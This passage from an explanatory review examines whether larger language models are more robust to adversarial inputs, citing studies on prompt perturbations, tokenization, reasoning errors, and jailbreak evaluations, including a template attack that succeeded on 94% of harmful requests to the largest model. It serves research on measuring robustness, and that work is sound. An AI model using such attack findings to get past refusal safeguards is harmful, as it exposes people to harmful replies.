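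*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more consistent benefit for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The paper combines a theorem with tests of 21 released models. Robustness to adversarial changes in the prompt generally rose with capacity, but there were exceptions. For example, a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters had a lower robustness score than a 12-layer model from the same family with 590 million parameters.

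Two other studies used changes that did not target a particular model's weaknesses. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text split into tokens in random, unusual ways. The relative loss of performance fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, with most of the drop by 8 billion. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) examines errors and other changes inserted into a model's step-by-step reasoning. A tenfold increase in size raised the robustness score by 0.194 for arithmetic errors but by only 0.006 for unnecessary steps. As with the corrupted photographs, these results don't measure resistance to a worst-case attack.

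### Why the image theory transfers poorly to text

The theory for image classifiers relies on small, continuous changes to the input, but text changes by whole tokens. A language model converts each token into a vector, and the bound h/L on the distance to the decision boundary applies to these vectors. If the nearest alternative token is 1 unit away and the guaranteed distance is 0.1, every substitution falls outside that distance, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them as a successful attack.

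The margin condition is also hard to meet. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word and have opposite labels. A classifier can withstand every one-word change only if texts with different labels are more than two such changes apart. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes how researchers have therefore used rules of thumb to preserve meaning, such as replacing words only with synonyms. Howe and colleagues added only text that they expected to leave the correct label unchanged, and checked samples by hand where the task didn't guarantee it. This restriction resembles the revised definition of Suggala and colleagues, which excludes perturbations that change the correct answer.

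Refusing harmful requests differs even more from image classification. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural radius within which to test a model. An open-ended request also has many acceptable replies, so it has no single correct label for defining a Bayes-optimal classifier or a class margin.

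Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. If small models give more of these harmless replies, the measured success rate will exaggerate the benefit of size.

Weak attacks can also distort the comparison. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), automatic attacks on text usually succeed well below 100% of the time even against undefended models, and people still find better attacks. The gradient-based attack in the table above may therefore have succeeded less often against larger models partly because its search worked less well on them. The template attack, which does no search, succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model.
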